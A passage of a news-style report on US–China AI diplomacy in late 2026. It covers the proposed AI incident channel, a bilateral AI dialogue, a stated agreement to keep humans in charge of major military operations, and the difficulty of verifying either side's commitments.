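Shortly before the September summit, negotiators proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The presidents then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

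In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not say that either side would check the other's tests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, even if AI helped to plan it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verification would be very difficult, because an inspector would need to see inside military command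 systems to know whether a person had made the decision.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Any formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an economist who thinks Trump is less able to deliver on his promises since his party lost control of Congress in November. On 3 December the American companies in the White House accord promised minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, but the accord does not cover Chinese developers.

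By early December 2026, neither government had announced an agreement that would let one country verify the other's AI development. The incident channel depends on each side choosing to report, and the promise about military decisions has no published text. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
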